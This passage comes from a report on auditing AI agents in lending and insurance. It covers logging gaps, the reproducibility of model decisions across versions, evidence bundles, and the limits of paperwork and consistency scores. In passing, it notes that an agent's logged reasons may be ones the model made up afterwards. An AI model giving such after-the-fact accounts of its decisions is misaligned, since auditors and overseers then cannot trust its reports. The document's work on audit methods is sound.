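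The program that checks case records would probably have labelled these cases COMPLETE, because the old policy was still the latest approved version. Guda and colleagues suggest sending affected cases to a person as soon as a newer version is waiting for approval. They are not entirely consistent, since they describe the approval step as the cause of the failure in one place and as the remedy in another.

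The second failure was that the tools logged their calls without case numbers, so an auditor who started from a refused application couldn't find the calls that had led to it. The lender had to change and retest every tool. A firm can avoid this rework by requiring case numbers in the logs before it builds or buys tools.

The third problem remains unsolved. The product's two-step login required two working contact channels, and roughly one in nine applicants had only one, usually because they had lost access to an old email address. These applicants never entered the system and have no case numbers, so an auditor who samples only cases would not learn that the lender had turned them away. Counting them as applicants lowers the same-day share from 80% to about 71% (8/9 × 4/5).

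### Rebuilding a decision and running it again

A complete log shows what an agent read and did, but the reasons it contains may be ones the model made up afterwards. To test them, an auditor can run the old decision again with one fact changed. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, argues that firms often lose the ability to do this. Han defines a "Verifiability Gap" for each decision:

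**gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)**

The more authority an agent has, the more verification its decisions require. Han doesn't quantify the gap for any real decision, but four experiments show how firms can lose the evidence.

The clearest example uses no language model. Han trained a simple credit model on records of real applicants, then retrained it with more data and the same rules. Overall accuracy barely changed, but 23 of 1,937 decisions were different. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, just below the 0.55 threshold for refusal, so the new version referred her to a person, whereas the old one had refused her. A lender that had kept only the new version couldn't explain the refusal. With the old version, Han could change one factor at a time and confirm that each stated reason had mattered.

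The provider of a hosted language model controls which versions remain available. Han ran 32 invented financial cases on four successive releases of Claude Opus over 185 days. By the third release, three of the 32 decisions had changed, all towards caution. Claude Opus 5 does not accept the setting that minimises randomness. Even with that setting on, a dated release of another hosted model gave a different answer in 1 of 320 runs.

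Rearranging the agents can matter more than changing the model. Han ran the same small model on the same cases, first as a single agent and then as a chain of ten, and only 16 of 32 decisions matched. An insurer that splits its claims agent into one agent that reads and another that pays should therefore repeat its tests of ordinary decisions as well as its attack tests.

Han recommends that firms keep an "executable evidence bundle" for decisions, containing:

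- the model itself, if the firm runs it;
- the exact data that each tool received and returned;
- the settings for randomness;
- the messages between agents;
- the thresholds that applied at the time.

If a provider won't release the old model, Han advises giving the agent less authority or running a model locally. A local model can be less secure, because some of the models that firms can run themselves did badly in the attack tests. An insurer could instead keep the payment rules in ordinary software, which it can store and run again, and use the hosted model only to read documents. The bundle also contains claimants' medical records, so the insurer has to protect it as carefully as the claims system.

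### Paperwork and tests that can fail

A common objection to audits is that they reward paperwork. A department that knows an auditor will ask for a risk assessment, a model description and an approval record will produce all three, but the agent may be no safer. Han similarly argues that a firm can collect more documents without becoming easier to audit if those documents leave out the model version, the tools' responses or the messages between agents.

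Consistency scores can also mislead. In Han's last experiment, a small language model with randomness switched off gave identical answers and records each time it assessed the same 32 real credit applications. An audit that measured only consistency would have given it a perfect score. But the model had approved every application, including 12 that the earlier credit model had refused. Auditors should therefore include cases that ought to have different outcomes.

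Tests on the live system address much of the objection because good documents can't make them succeed. An auditor can submit a payment of 501 euros and see whether the payment system rejects it. At the lender, internal audit discovered the outdated policy when it compared the agent's actions with what the policy now required. This is only one deployment, described by the people who built it, but a review of documents alone would probably miss this kind of fault.

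Passing a live test is evidence only about the settings on that day, and a department that knows about the test in advance can prepare for it. The auditor can limit such preparation by choosing the cases and timing herself. She usually can't examine a vendor's model, so the firm needs a contract that requires the vendor to notify it of material changes. Polsinelli recommends such clauses, along with audit rights, and the insurance commissioners' draft includes questions on how insurers learn of vendors' changes.

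Documents are still necessary because an auditor needs a specific claim to test. If a document says "The agent can pay at most 500 euros without approval, and only to the account on the policy", an auditor can disprove that in minutes if it is false. The insurer shouldn't assign a lower risk class based on a statement like "The agent operates under robust governance", which is too vague to test.
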